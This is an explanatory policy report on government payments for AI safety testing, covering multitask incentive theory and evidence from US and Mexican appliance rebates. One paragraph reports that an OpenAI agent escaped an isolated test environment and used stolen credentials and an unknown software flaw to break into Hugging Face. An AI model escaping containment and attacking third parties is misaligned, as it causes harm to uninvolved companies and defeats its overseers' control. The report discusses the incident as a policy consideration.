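# Paying for AI safety testing: subsidies, certification and government purchasing, and the shift toward what is easy to measure

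## What the instruments are and why paying for measured safety can reduce other safety work

Governments can require AI companies to test their systems for danger or reward them for doing so. The rewards include tax credits, prizes, certificates, and public contracts open only to tested products. They are meant to get developers to run tests they would otherwise skip. But a developer may collect the reward for tests it would have run anyway, and it may take staff and computing power for the tests from safety work that no test measures.

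A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI system has dangerous abilities, behaves harmfully, or has safeguards that hold up. Testers may ask a model to break into a practice computer network, check whether it breaks a rule to finish a task, or try to get past its refusal to help with a weapon. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) uses the term more narrowly, for tests of dangerous capabilities that inform a decision to release a model or continue training it. Of 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, it classes nine as safety evaluations, 31 as work on better ways of using human feedback in training, and 19 as interpretability, the attempt to work out from a model's internal numbers how it reasons. The count is more than two years old and omits the companies'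 unpublished work, but it gives an idea of how much safety work lies outside testing.

Safety work is measured if a rewarded test records it, and unmeasured otherwise, so what counts as measured depends on which test is rewarded. If a government pays only for tests of hacking ability, a careful study of whether the same model would help someone build a biological weapon is unmeasured, even though it is also an evaluation.

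### Why a developer may test too little

A developer pays the whole cost of a test but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a test costs $2 million and lowers the expected damage from a model by $5 million. If only $1 million of that damage would have fallen on the developer, the developer loses $1 million by running the test, though society gains $3 million. Economists call harm that falls on others an external cost, and such costs are the standard argument for a subsidy.

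Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use an example from the economists Greenwald and Stiglitz. Homeowners with fire insurance have too little reason to prevent or fight fires, so a government subsidy for fire extinguishers can make sense. The subsidy pays for extinguishers, which an official can count, but doesn't directly encourage homeowners to be careful with candles.

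AI developers had their own example in July 2026. The Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that an OpenAI agent escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to hack into Hugging Face, another AI company. The break-in hit a company that wasn't running the test. It also complicates the argument for a subsidy because it happened during testing. Subsidizing more tests of powerful models creates more chances for one to escape, unless the subsidy also covers containment.

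Courts may make developers pay some of the cost. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident, alleging a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Developers who expect to pay in such cases will have more reason to test without a subsidy.

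Companies also have other motives for safety work. Delaney and colleagues list three: reputation with customers and recruits, regulation, and usefulness, since some safety techniques also improve the product. Training on human ratings, for example, began as a safety technique and also made models more helpful. The shortfall therefore varies with the kind of work. Delaney and colleagues expected company motives to stay weak for three kinds of research: building small demonstrations of AI deception to study, understanding how interactions between AI systems endanger people, and designing systems that are safe by construction. Rewarding companies for passing today's tests would do little to encourage any of this research.

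### The four instruments

With a subsidy or tax credit, taxpayers cover part of a developer's testing costs. A grant can be paid before the work starts, while a tax credit comes when the company files its return. The amount usually depends on how much the developer spends, so a developer whose model fails every test can receive as much as one whose model passes.

With a prize, the sponsor names a result and pays a fixed sum afterwards to whoever reaches it. This suits a goal that the sponsor can recognise but does not know how to reach. It is much less suitable for a small company short of cash, because entrants pay for their own attempts and get nothing if they fail.

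Tiered certification has several levels, each requiring more proof or better performance than the one below. The government may pay nothing. Typically the developer pays an assessor, then recovers the money from customers who prefer certified products, or from a tax office or purchasing department that accepts the certificate as proof.

Conditional procurement means buying only from suppliers that meet a stated requirement, such as passing a safety evaluation. The agency pays through the contract price, and the supplier usually has to meet the requirement at its own expense before it can win the contract. The strength of the incentive therefore depends on how much the supplier wants government business. The agency may require only self-attestation, a signed statement from the supplier that it meets the requirement, with no outside check.

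Each of these schemes needs a written definition of what qualifies. A tax credit is usually based on the amount spent, and a prize on the result achieved. Certificates and contracts can depend on either results or documents and signatures, which are cheaper to produce.

### What developers already do or must do

Additionality is the share of the rewarded activity that would not have happened without the reward. Estimating it requires a baseline of what developers would do unpaid. By December 2026, the largest American developers were already doing a fair amount.

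The US government does some of the testing itself, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what a model can do without them. Anthropic and OpenAI signed similar agreements in 2024, which continue under updated terms, according to Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

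The unit has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press found in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that it has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent head. It has also stopped publishing its research, so outsiders can no longer tell from its reports how much testing the agreements produce. Without knowing how much testing already takes place, nobody can show that a future subsidy increased it.

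In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 set up a second, narrower federal arrangement, a voluntary scheme under which developers may give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. The order rules out any mandatory licence, as the law firm Mintz notes in *AI* (2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the scheme deals with hacking ability. The White House completed the scheme in August but had not released the text by September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

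AI companies have also made promises of their own. Six signed an accord with the White House in September 2026 that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The administration has not said how it will monitor them. Two months later, OpenAI named four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, that will get what it calls deep access to its models and internal systems. ITPro, in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, attributes the move, which involved no subsidy, to political pressure, and OpenAI itself cited the accord.

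State laws set the compulsory part of the baseline. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) says that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share the same core regulatory template. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) requires these developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model. Both SB 53 and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

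| Law | In force from | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Outside evaluation | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | Developer discloses how far it used outside evaluators | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Developer discloses whether it used them | $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours | Yearly independent audit | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

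The Paypers reported New York's starting date and fine in "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026), and also that the state has opened registration for large developers. The Illinois fines come from the law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Legislators fought hardest over outside evaluation. According to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), by the think tank CSIS, drafts of both the New York and the California bills required third-party evaluation, but the requirement was removed from both before they were signed. Illinois kept it as an audit of whether the developer has complied with the law's own duties on frameworks and reports, which is quite different from having an outsider test the model afresh.

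In the text of SB 53, California's legislature found that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but complained that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. Paying a large developer to publish a framework would now buy almost nothing new, and from 2028 the same will be true of a yearly compliance audit. Payments could add more among companies below the revenue cutoff and in tests for harms smaller than a catastrophe. They could also fund deeper testing, because California and Illinois both let each developer set its own thresholds for what counts as dangerous.

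### Four ways a reward can disappoint

A free rider is a recipient paid for something it would have done anyway, like a household that collects a rebate on a refrigerator it had already decided to buy. Google DeepMind agreed to government tests in May 2026 without a tax credit, so if a credit for testing before release were introduced, the company would be a free rider to the extent that the credit covered those tests. Free riding wastes public money but leaves safety unchanged.

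Substitution is a shift of effort from unmeasured to measured safety work because only measured work earns a reward, and it can leave safety worse. The classic example comes from schools, where opponents of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores argue that teachers will stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking in order to drill the basic skills on the exam.

Schools also provide an example of gaming, which means raising a measured result without making the improvement it is supposed to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her geography classes the answers to statewide tests. She did this to improve her own performance rating, and her pupils' scores did not measure what they had learned.

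Rebound occurs when an improvement prompts extra use that cancels some or all of the benefit. For example, if a company's customer-service chatbot earns a safety certificate, the company might start letting it issue refunds without a human check. Each conversation would be safer than before, but the company could still lose more money to errors.

Each of these failures requires a different method to detect. Economists can detect free riding by comparing rewarded developers with similar ones that got nothing. To detect substitution, investigators have to examine budgets and staff time for work outside the test, information that a testing scheme does not collect. They can detect gaming by applying a second measure that the developer did not prepare for, and rebound by counting total harm instead of harm per use.

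### The multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom developed a formal theory of substitution to explain why so many employment contracts pay a fixed wage even where the employer could measure and reward output. Earlier models gave the worker one task. In their model, a worker (the agent) divides effort among several tasks, and an employer (the principal) benefits from all of them but can measure only some. Pay has a fixed part and a part that rises with measured performance. The performance-based part makes the agent work harder and also shifts the agent's attention from one task to another. Below, the government is the principal and the AI developer is the agent.

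Let the developer choose an amount m of measured safety work and an amount u of unmeasured safety work. Each unit of either brings it a private gain of 6, through reputation or a better product. Its total cost is

½(m² + u² + 2γmu).

The number γ (gamma) describes how the two kinds of work affect each other's cost. One more unit of m costs about m + γu, so when γ is positive, doing a lot of u makes m more expensive. The developer expands each kind of work until the cost of one more unit equals the gain:

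m + γu = 6 and u + γm = 6.

With γ = 0.5, m and u both equal 4. Suppose the government then offers a subsidy of 3 for each unit of m. The gain from measured work rises to 9, and the first equation becomes m + 0.5u = 9. Measured work doubles to m = 8, while unmeasured work falls by half to u = 2.

Measured work rose by 4 units and unmeasured work fell by 2, so total safety falls if a unit of u prevents more than twice as much harm as a unit of m. More generally, each extra unit of m displaces γ units of u as long as the developer still does some unmeasured work, so the subsidy reduces safety if a unit of u prevents more than 1/γ times as much harm as a unit of m. This threshold is lower when the two kinds of work compete more closely, because γ is then higher. The subsidy also allows free riding, since half of the 3 × 8 = 24 the government pays goes to the 4 units the developer was already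 doing.

The government can still gain from a smaller subsidy. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best reward for a measured task when the other task cannot be measured at all:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

B₁ and B₂ are the principal's marginal gains from the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how more of one task changes the marginal cost of the other, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task's marginal cost rises. The denominator shrinks the reward when the measure is noisy (σ₁²) and the agent dislikes risk (r). With a perfect measure, the denominator equals 1, and in the example above the formula reduces to B₁ − γB₂.

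Suppose each unit of measured or unmeasured work prevents harm to others worth 3. The formula then gives a subsidy of 3 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, rather than the 3 that the external-cost argument alone would imply. Society's net benefit is the developer's gains plus the harm prevented to others, minus the cost of the work. The subsidy itself is a transfer, so it doesn't change the total directly. The net benefit is 48 with no subsidy and 49.5 with a subsidy of 1.5. With a subsidy of 3, the government spends 24 and the net benefit is again 48. If each unit of unmeasured work instead prevented harm worth 6, the best subsidy would be zero.

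Holmstrom and Milgrom's best-known result covers the extreme case in which the agent divides a single pool of effort between two tasks and finds an hour on either equally burdensome (γ = 1 in the example). Any positive reward for the measured task then draws all effort away from the unmeasured one. They consider a home contractor whose punctuality the owner can measure but whose attention to detail nobody can. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best contract pays a fixed sum and no bonus, even if the contractor does not mind risk. The proof assumes the contractor is willing to do some good work without a bonus. The corresponding assumption for AI is that developers do some unmeasured safety work for their own reasons, since otherwise a subsidy would have none to displace.

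γ can also be negative. At γ = −0.5, each kind of work makes the other cheaper, and the developer does 12 units of each without a subsidy. The same payment of 3 per unit raises m to 16 and u to 14. Additionality in the subsidised work is lower than in the earlier example, since 12 of the 16 units would have been done anyway, compared with 4 of 8. Yet total work rises by 6 units instead of 2. An auditor who looked only at measured work would prefer the earlier result, even though the subsidy there halved unmeasured work.

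Inside an AI company, shared staff and computing power raise γ. The people who can design a good test of deception could often be studying its causes instead, and a processor running an evaluation can't also run an interpretability experiment. This effect is strongest over a few months, while headcount and hardware are fixed, and it weakens if the company can hire. Shared tools, by contrast, lower γ. A monitoring system built to score a test may also catch misbehaviour in daily use, and a test that exposes a strange failure gives researchers something to explain.

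OpenAI's agreements with its outside evaluators could both take time from other safety work and support it. According to ITPro, the assessors' access includes discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work, who can't spend those hours on other tasks. But Goodfire will analyse models during training to help with debugging, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's existing alignment evaluations. A company's records of staff hours and computing use, before and after a reward began, would show which effect was larger.

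A government can also change who does the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should group the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, and offer strong rewards only for the first. Paying outside evaluators to run tests, while the developer's own researchers stay on fixed salaries, follows the same logic. This protects the unmeasured work only if the two kinds of work draw on separate resources. If a developer pays for outside tests from its general safety budget, or has to lend its researchers to the evaluators for weeks at a time, testing still takes money or staff time from its other safety work.

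## Rebates for efficient appliances in the United States and Mexico

Rebates for household appliances are a good test of whether a reward changes what people do. Shops record what people buy and electricity companies record how much power they use afterwards, so economists can estimate how many recipients would have bought an efficient appliance anyway and how much energy the others saved. The United States and Mexico each launched a large rebate programme in 2009. In both countries, economists later found far smaller savings than the official estimates.

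### How the American rebates worked

That year's economic stimulus law created the American programme, nicknamed Cash for Appliances, which gave state governments $300 million for rebates on appliances with the Energy Star label. A model earns the label if it beats the federal minimum efficiency standard for its category by a certain percentage, so a state that tied its rebate to the label did not have to test appliances itself.

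The federal government divided the money among the states by population, and each state chose its own rebates and dates. Houde and Aldy (2017), in *Consumers’ Response to State Energy Efficient Appliance Rebate Programs*, describe the result as 50 different programmes. The rebate for a refrigerator was $50 in Connecticut and $200 in California. The programme lasted less than a week in Iowa and 91 weeks in Alaska. Most states accepted any labelled refrigerator, though several set a stricter test for clothes washers and dishwashers.

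The Department of Energy had details of all 1.8 million rebates, but a list of claimants can't show what they would have bought without the money. Houde and Aldy therefore used a national retailer's sales records from January 2008 to November 2012, which included buyers who got no rebate. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a place where a policy has started with the change over the same weeks in places where it hasn't. For example, if refrigerator sales rise by 12% in one state in the week its rebates begin, and by 2% that week in states without rebates, the method attributes the other 10 percentage points to the rebate.

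This method works only because the states started at different times. The results would be misleading if states had launched their rebates when local demand was already rising or falling. Houde and Aldy interviewed administrators in several states and concluded that the timing was mostly haphazard, because none of the states had run a large rebate programme before and each plan had to go back and forth with Washington for approval.

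### How many purchases were additional

In the first week of a programme, a $100 rebate raised refrigerator sales by 14%. But sales had been 2 to 4% below normal in some of the nine weeks before, because people who had heard about the rebates were waiting for them. When Houde and Aldy widened the window to three months on either side of the programme, they no longer found any effect on sales, the market share of labelled appliances, or the energy use of the appliances sold.

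Houde and Aldy estimated free riding by comparing the extra sales of labelled appliances with the number of rebates. For every 1,000 refrigerator rebates claimed, sales of labelled refrigerators rose by 285, so the other 715 claimants would have bought one at that time anyway. Many of the 285 had only moved their purchase by a few weeks. When Houde and Aldy included sales in the weeks around the programme, only 80 of the 1,000 purchases were additional.

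| | Refrigerators | Clothes washers | Dishwashers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label's share of sales before the programme | 46% | 53% | 75% |
| Average price paid | $1,112 | $698 | $543 |
| Average rebate | $128 | $107 | $84 |
| Claimants who would have bought a labelled model at the same time | 71.5% | 69.3% | 70.6% |
| The same, plus those who only changed the date | 92.0% | 90.5% | 85.9% |
| Rebate spending per kilowatt-hour saved | $1.10 | $0.21 | $0.46 |

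Across the three appliances, about 70% of claimants were free riders and another 15 to 20% only changed when they bought, so roughly one claim in ten led to an additional efficient purchase. With an average refrigerator rebate of $128, the states paid about $1,280 for each additional efficient refrigerator, which is more than the average refrigerator cost. The figure rises to $1,600 using the 8% rate for refrigerators alone.

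Houde and Aldy's first-week results imply that buyers whom the rebate persuaded chose refrigerators that used only about 67 kilowatt-hours a year less than the ones they would otherwise have bought. At 11.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly the American price at the time, that saved each of them about $8 a year.

Clothes washers did much better, even though nearly as many of their buyers were free riders. Labelled washers used less than half as much electricity as unlabelled ones, so each additional purchase saved far more. Even so, the states spent $0.21 per kilowatt-hour on washers, well above the average of $0.06 for programmes run by electricity companies. These figures assume that an appliance lasts 15 years and that the rebate persuaded people to replace their old one five years early. If nobody replaced an appliance early, the highest cost rises from $1.10 to $1.64.

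D&R International, a consulting firm hired by the Department of Energy to evaluate the programme, estimated that each refrigerator rebate saved 116 kilowatt-hours a year. Houde and Aldy could not reach that number even when they assumed there were no free riders. They estimated a cost of $1.10 per kilowatt-hour saved, which implies that a $128 rebate saved about 116 kilowatt-hours over the refrigerator's whole life.

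The programme was also meant to get money to households during a recession, and rebates to free riders do that as well as any others. Houde and Aldy relied on the energy ratings printed on appliances and did not account for any changes in what manufacturers chose to make.

### Why the label favoured larger refrigerators

Houde and Aldy found that the rebates also pushed people toward bigger and fancier models. The cause was the formula behind the label. Federal law sets a maximum energy use for each type of refrigerator, and the maximum rises with size. Davis, Fuchs and Gertler (2012), in *Cash for Coolers*, give the formula for a model with the freezer on top and no ice dispenser in the door:

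maximum kilowatt-hours per year = 9.80 × V + 276,

where V is the refrigerator's adjusted volume in cubic feet. To earn the label in 2010, a refrigerator had to use at least 20% less than its own maximum.

For example, a small model with V = 15 has a legal maximum of 423 kilowatt-hours a year and a label limit of 338. A large model with V = 25 has a legal maximum of 521 and a label limit of 417. If the small model uses 350 kilowatt-hours and the large one uses 410, only the large one earns a rebate. A buyer who switches from the small model to the large one gets the rebate but uses 60 kilowatt-hours more each year.

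Features had a similar effect. A refrigerator with an ice dispenser in the door has its own formula, 10.20 × V + 356. At V = 20, that raises the label's limit from 378 to 448 kilowatt-hours.

A rebate could lead to a larger refrigerator in two ways. The labelled models on sale were already 5.3% larger on average, so a buyer looking for one was likely to get more space. The rebate also left buyers with more money, and they spent some of it on size. Houde and Aldy separate the two effects by comparing the models on sale with the ones people bought. Buyers persuaded by the rebate bought refrigerators 8.3% larger than they would have otherwise. The range on sale explains about 5 percentage points of that increase, and extra spending explains the other 3. These buyers were also 25% less likely to choose a model with the freezer on top, a style that tends to use less energy.

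Most of them still saved some electricity. Their new refrigerators used 12% less than unlabelled ones, whereas a labelled refrigerator of the same size and style would have used close to 20% less. Upgrading therefore eliminated about two-fifths of the saving that the label implied.

This is substitution in the sense of the multitask model. A household can save electricity by buying a more efficient refrigerator or a smaller one. The label measured efficiency for a given size and gave no credit for choosing a smaller model, so the rebate drew buyers toward efficiency rather than smaller size.

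Rebates could instead reward low electricity use regardless of an appliance's size. Houde and Aldy estimated the effect of limiting rebates to the models that used the least electricity. The cost per kilowatt-hour saved would have fallen for refrigerators and dishwashers but not for clothes washers. With free riding at 70% or more, it would still have been over 8 cents for refrigerators and dishwashers. Households would also have had to give up space and features they wanted, a loss that the cost per kilowatt-hour leaves out.

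### Mexico's replacement programme

Mexico's programme, which economists call Cash for Coolers, gave households money toward a new refrigerator or air conditioner only if they handed over a working one of the same type that was at least ten years old. The retailer took the old appliance away for destruction. The new one had to beat the national efficiency standard by 5%, and a new refrigerator could be no more than 2 cubic feet larger than the old one. The cash payment was about $140 or $80, with the larger sum going to households that used little electricity.

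*Cash for Coolers* (Davis, Fuchs and Gertler, 2014) reports that 1.9 million households replaced an appliance between 2009 and 2012. The economists had the electricity bills of every residential customer in Mexico, so they could measure consumption without relying on ratings. In the 2012 draft, they matched each household that took part with the nearest one on the meter reader's route that didn't, often the house next door, and compared how the two households' bills changed.

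A new refrigerator cut a household's electricity use by 8%, about a quarter of what analysts had predicted, while a new air conditioner increased it. Davis and colleagues calculate that the programme spent over $500 for each ton of carbon dioxide it avoided. When the draft appeared in 2012, a permit to emit a ton in the European Union's carbon market cost about $10, so Mexico could have avoided far more emissions for the same money by buying permits and leaving them unused.

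Mexico's programme had free riders too. *Free Riders and the High Cost of Energy-Efficiency Subsidies* (Boomhower and Davis, 2013) compares households just below and just above the programme's cutoffs for electricity use. Those just below a cutoff got a larger subsidy but were otherwise nearly identical, so the difference in participation shows the effect of the extra money. Raising the air conditioner subsidy from $110 to $170 brought in only 21% more participants. For every 100 households that would have joined at $110, the government paid $20,570 to 121 households instead of $11,000 to 100, or about $456 for each extra household.

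Boomhower and Davis estimate that about a third of participants would have replaced their appliance without a subsidy, which made each kilowatt-hour saved about 50% more expensive than it looked. But in Mexico, even these participants had to give up their old appliance. Many households there had no refrigerator, and old ones sold well second-hand. Davis and colleagues point out that destroying the old appliance stopped another family from running it for years. That saved electricity, but it was hard on the families who would have bought it.

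### Why the savings fell short

Rebound can explain only part of the shortfall. An efficient air conditioner is cheaper to run, so people run it more. This probably happened in Mexico, where electricity use rose in summer but hardly at all in winter. But rebound can't explain much about refrigerators, which most households leave plugged in all day whatever they cost to run.

Rebound also does not easily explain all of the air conditioner result. Davis and colleagues assume people had been using their air conditioners for about 750 hours a year. Over the previous ten years new models had become 13% more efficient, which at 750 hours would save about 100 kilowatt-hours a year. Electricity use instead rose by about 80 kilowatt-hours. For rebound to explain all of this, households would have had to run their air conditioners 26% more in response to a 13% fall in running costs. An earlier American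 estimate of this response to cost was about one-seventh as large. Poorer households in a hot country may well respond more than Americans do, but Davis and colleagues think it more likely that several causes combined.

One reason the savings fell short was the forecast itself. The World Bank had predicted that a new refrigerator would save about 480 kilowatt-hours a year and a new air conditioner 1,200. The air conditioner figure is twelve times what Davis and colleagues' assumptions imply, even if nobody had changed their habits. The old appliances may also have used less electricity than the forecasters supposed. Some were probably broken or barely working, despite rules requiring them to work, and replacing a broken air conditioner with a working one increases electricity use. Almost 70% of the old refrigerators were only 10 to 14 years old, and just a tenth were 20 or older. The subsidy's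 design also limited the savings, because it paid more to households with low electricity use, and households with the most wasteful appliances tended not to qualify for the larger payment.

Added features account for some of the rest. Each extra cubic foot of refrigerator adds about 10 kilowatt-hours a year, and an ice dispenser in the door adds about 80, more than half of the 132 that the average replacement saved, according to the draft. New air conditioners were quieter and came with remote controls, so households may have run them longer, and used more electricity, for reasons unrelated to efficiency.

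Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, make this distinction in general terms, reserving "pure rebound" for what people do when efficiency improves and nothing else about the product changes. A government programme usually changes the product and its price as well, so the gap between forecast and result reflects several effects. They suggest that larger refrigerators, quieter air conditioners and the cash itself all contributed to the gap in Mexico.

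Pure rebound is usually modest. If a more efficient air conditioner should save 10 kilowatt-hours but extra use takes back 1, the rebound is 10%. Most estimates for driving and household electricity fall between 5 and 25% in the rich-country studies that Gillingham and colleagues consider reliable. Estimates from poorer countries fall in a similar range, but the evidence is weaker. Gillingham and colleagues find little support for "backfire", in which energy use ends up higher than before.

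Newer reviews give larger estimates, partly because they count more kinds of rebound. Schütt, Jacksohn and colleagues (2025), in *How to Explain the Huge Differences in Rebound Estimates*, combined 1,118 estimates from 43 studies and put the average total rebound for households at 41 to 52%. This includes indirect rebound, as when a family spends its petrol savings on a flight. *The rebound effect in road transport*, an OECD analysis of 76 studies, finds an average direct rebound of 12% in the short run and 32% in the long run, when people have had time to change their cars or move house. Even the highest of these averages leaves nearly half of the saving in place. For whole economies, where cheaper energy services may speed up growth, Stern (2025), in *The rebound effect*, notes that researchers still argue both for and against backfire.

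Studies of home heating can easily mistake a bad forecast for rebound. London Economics' *Comfort Taking Evidence Review* (2024), written for the British government, concludes that people generally turn up the heating after insulating their homes, but the estimates it reviewed varied too widely to give a single figure for the effect. Many studies measure rebound as the gap between predicted and actual savings. If the prediction was too high, they count the excess as a change in behaviour.

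*Decomposing the Wedge Between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs* (Christensen, Francisco and colleagues, 2021) breaks down the gap between projected and actual savings in an Illinois programme that insulates and seals the homes of poorer families. Errors in the engineering models accounted for up to 41% of the shortfall, mostly because the models overestimated the savings from wall insulation. Differences in the quality of contractors' work accounted for 43%, and rebound, meaning families turning up the heat, for only 6%.

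### A programme that did better

The Illinois finding about workmanship suggested paying contractors for better work, and in 2018 and 2019 researchers tried this with air sealing, which means closing the gaps through which a house loses heat. They randomly assigned 1,698 contracts to a high bonus, a low bonus or none, with the high rate two and a half times the low one, according to J-PAL's *The Effect of Incentive-Based Pay in the Weatherization Assistance Program*. NBER's *Contractor Incentives Improve Performance of Weatherization Program* reports that contractors earned the bonus by beating a target.

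Christensen, Francisco and Myers (2025) report in *Incentive-Based Pay and Building Decarbonization* that the bonuses raised natural gas savings by 24%, and that each dollar invested produced between $5.39 and $14.53 in benefits to society. The American rebates had only required a purchase, whereas these bonuses went to contractors, whose effort had been falling short, and depended on how well they did the job. Contractors who only met the target got nothing extra, which limited free riding. Because the researchers had chosen the contracts at random, the jobs without a bonus showed directly what contractors would have done for their ordinary pay.

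Air sealing may be an unusually easy case. A house with fewer leaks loses less heat, so the contractor has little to gain from improving the measured result in ways that don't help the family. The Energy Star formula left much more room to improve the measured result without advancing the goal.

### What carries over to AI testing

Before the rebates, three-quarters of the dishwashers sold and nearly half of the refrigerators already qualified for the label. A subsidy for AI safety tests could likewise pay for tests that would have been run anyway, because the leading AI developers already test their models without one.

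In the earlier example, a $2 million test cost the developer $1 million on balance but left society $3 million better off. A tax credit for half the cost of the test would be just enough to persuade the developer to run it. If only one in ten tests that receive the credit is additional, as with the appliances, the government spends $10 million for each extra test. Most of this money moves from taxpayers to developers, but Boomhower and Davis note that raising taxes also has a cost, because it discourages work and other useful activity. If that cost is 30 cents per dollar, it comes to $3 million and cancels the gain. If half of the tests are additional, the government spends $2 million for each extra test, and society keeps $2.4 million of the $3 million. A modest amount of free riding is tolerable when the subsidized product is valuable enough, but efficient refrigerators were not valuable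 enough to justify it.

Illinois reduced the problem by paying only for results above a target. A government could likewise pay only for testing beyond what developers already do, if it could establish that baseline.

Announcing a subsidy before it starts can also cause delays. The federal government announced the appliance rebates in July 2009, the first state started paying in December, and some buyers waited. Putting off a refrigerator purchase for a month does little harm, but a developer that put off a safety test until a tax credit began might release the model before testing it. Covering tests from the day of the announcement would remove the reason to wait.

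AI safety certification could include a rule like the size formula. A certificate might allow a larger number of harmful answers from a model with more abilities, on the grounds that more can go wrong. A developer could then qualify by adding abilities, and the certified model could be more dangerous than an uncertified one with fewer abilities.

Researchers would also find it much harder to tell whether payments for AI safety testing had worked. Houde and Aldy could compare dozens of states that started their rebates at different times, and Davis and colleagues had the electricity bills of more than 25 million households. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and a federal tax credit would normally reach all of them on the same day, so researchers would have no one to compare them with. Paying for tests at smaller developers in stages, or at random as in Illinois,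 would at least provide a comparison group.

The World Bank's forecast for Mexico looked reasonable until economists checked it against electricity bills. AI safety has no equivalent of the electricity meter. Like an appliance's energy rating, a test score predicts how a product will behave under conditions someone chose in advance. The incident reports that state laws require will record some of the actual harm, but they depend on developers noticing and reporting what went wrong. The catastrophes those laws are mainly meant to prevent are also so rare that several years without one would be very little evidence of whether the tests had helped.

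## The Energy Star label and other product tests that manufacturers know in advance

Houde and Aldy's study of the American rebates did not cover how manufacturers respond to the label. Manufacturers know the Energy Star test and its passing score before they design a refrigerator, so they can aim to just meet that score. A dishonest company can also design a product that does well only during the test.

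Energy Star is a pass-or-fail label. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which led the programme until 2026, at first required full-size refrigerators to use 10% less electricity than the legal maximum. It raised this to 15% in 2004 and 20% in April 2008. It usually announced a change exactly a year ahead, and models that no longer qualified lost the label. Applying for the label cost manufacturers almost nothing, because federal law already required them to measure every model's electricity use. A refrigerator that uses 35% less electricity than the legal maximum gets the same label as one that uses 20% less. Shoppers who want to know the difference have to read a second, compulsory label that estimates running costs.

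### How manufacturers responded

Houde (2022), in *Bunching with the Stars*, used government records of the refrigerators on sale in the United States from 2003 to 2011 and a large retailer's sales records. The models formed two clusters, one at the legal maximum for energy use and the other exactly at the label's requirement. Economists call it bunching when products cluster just past a threshold that earns a reward. Each manufacturer tended to make both kinds. When the EPA announced a stricter requirement, new models that met it appeared within the year.

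By the manufacturers' own measurements, the labelled refrigerators did use less electricity, so bunching at the requirement isn't the same as gaming it. The labelled refrigerators' share of the models on sale also grew over time, but few models went well beyond the requirement unless the EPA had announced a stricter one.

Air conditioners bunched in much the same way. Dishwashers and clothes washers bunched less tightly, and many washers comfortably exceeded the requirement. The requirements for both appliances combined energy and water use, and Houde suggests that manufacturers found it harder to hit an exact score on both measures.

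Certified refrigerators also differed in ways that had nothing to do with electricity.

| | Never certified | Certified under the 2008 requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use per year | 615 kWh | 504 kWh |
| Manufacturer's suggested price | $1,540 | $1,719 |
| Has an ice maker | 40% | 71% |
| Stainless steel finish | 9% | 25% |
| Metal door handle | 15% | 30% |
| Warranty | 1.12 years | 1.03 years |

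The label allows extra electricity for ice makers, which helps explain why more certified models had one. It doesn't explain the stainless steel and metal handles, which earn no allowance. Richer households were more likely to buy certified refrigerators, and Houde thinks manufacturers combined the label with other features these buyers would pay for.

Because of those features, the difference in average price does not measure the value of the label itself, so Houde used three other comparisons. When the EPA tightened the requirement in 2008, 1,193 of the 2,752 models at the retailer lost the label, though nothing about the machines had changed. Their suggested prices fell by 1.7 to 5.9% relative to those of other models. In 2010, 21 models lost the label without warning after a competitor reported that they used more electricity than their makers had stated. Their suggested prices fell by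 about 6%, and the prices customers paid fell by 1 to 4%. Houde also found 50 pairs of refrigerators that looked the same to a shopper but used different amounts of electricity. The markup over the wholesale price was 0.9 to 2.6 percentage points higher if a model had the label. Overall, he estimates that the label is worth 1 to 6% of the price.

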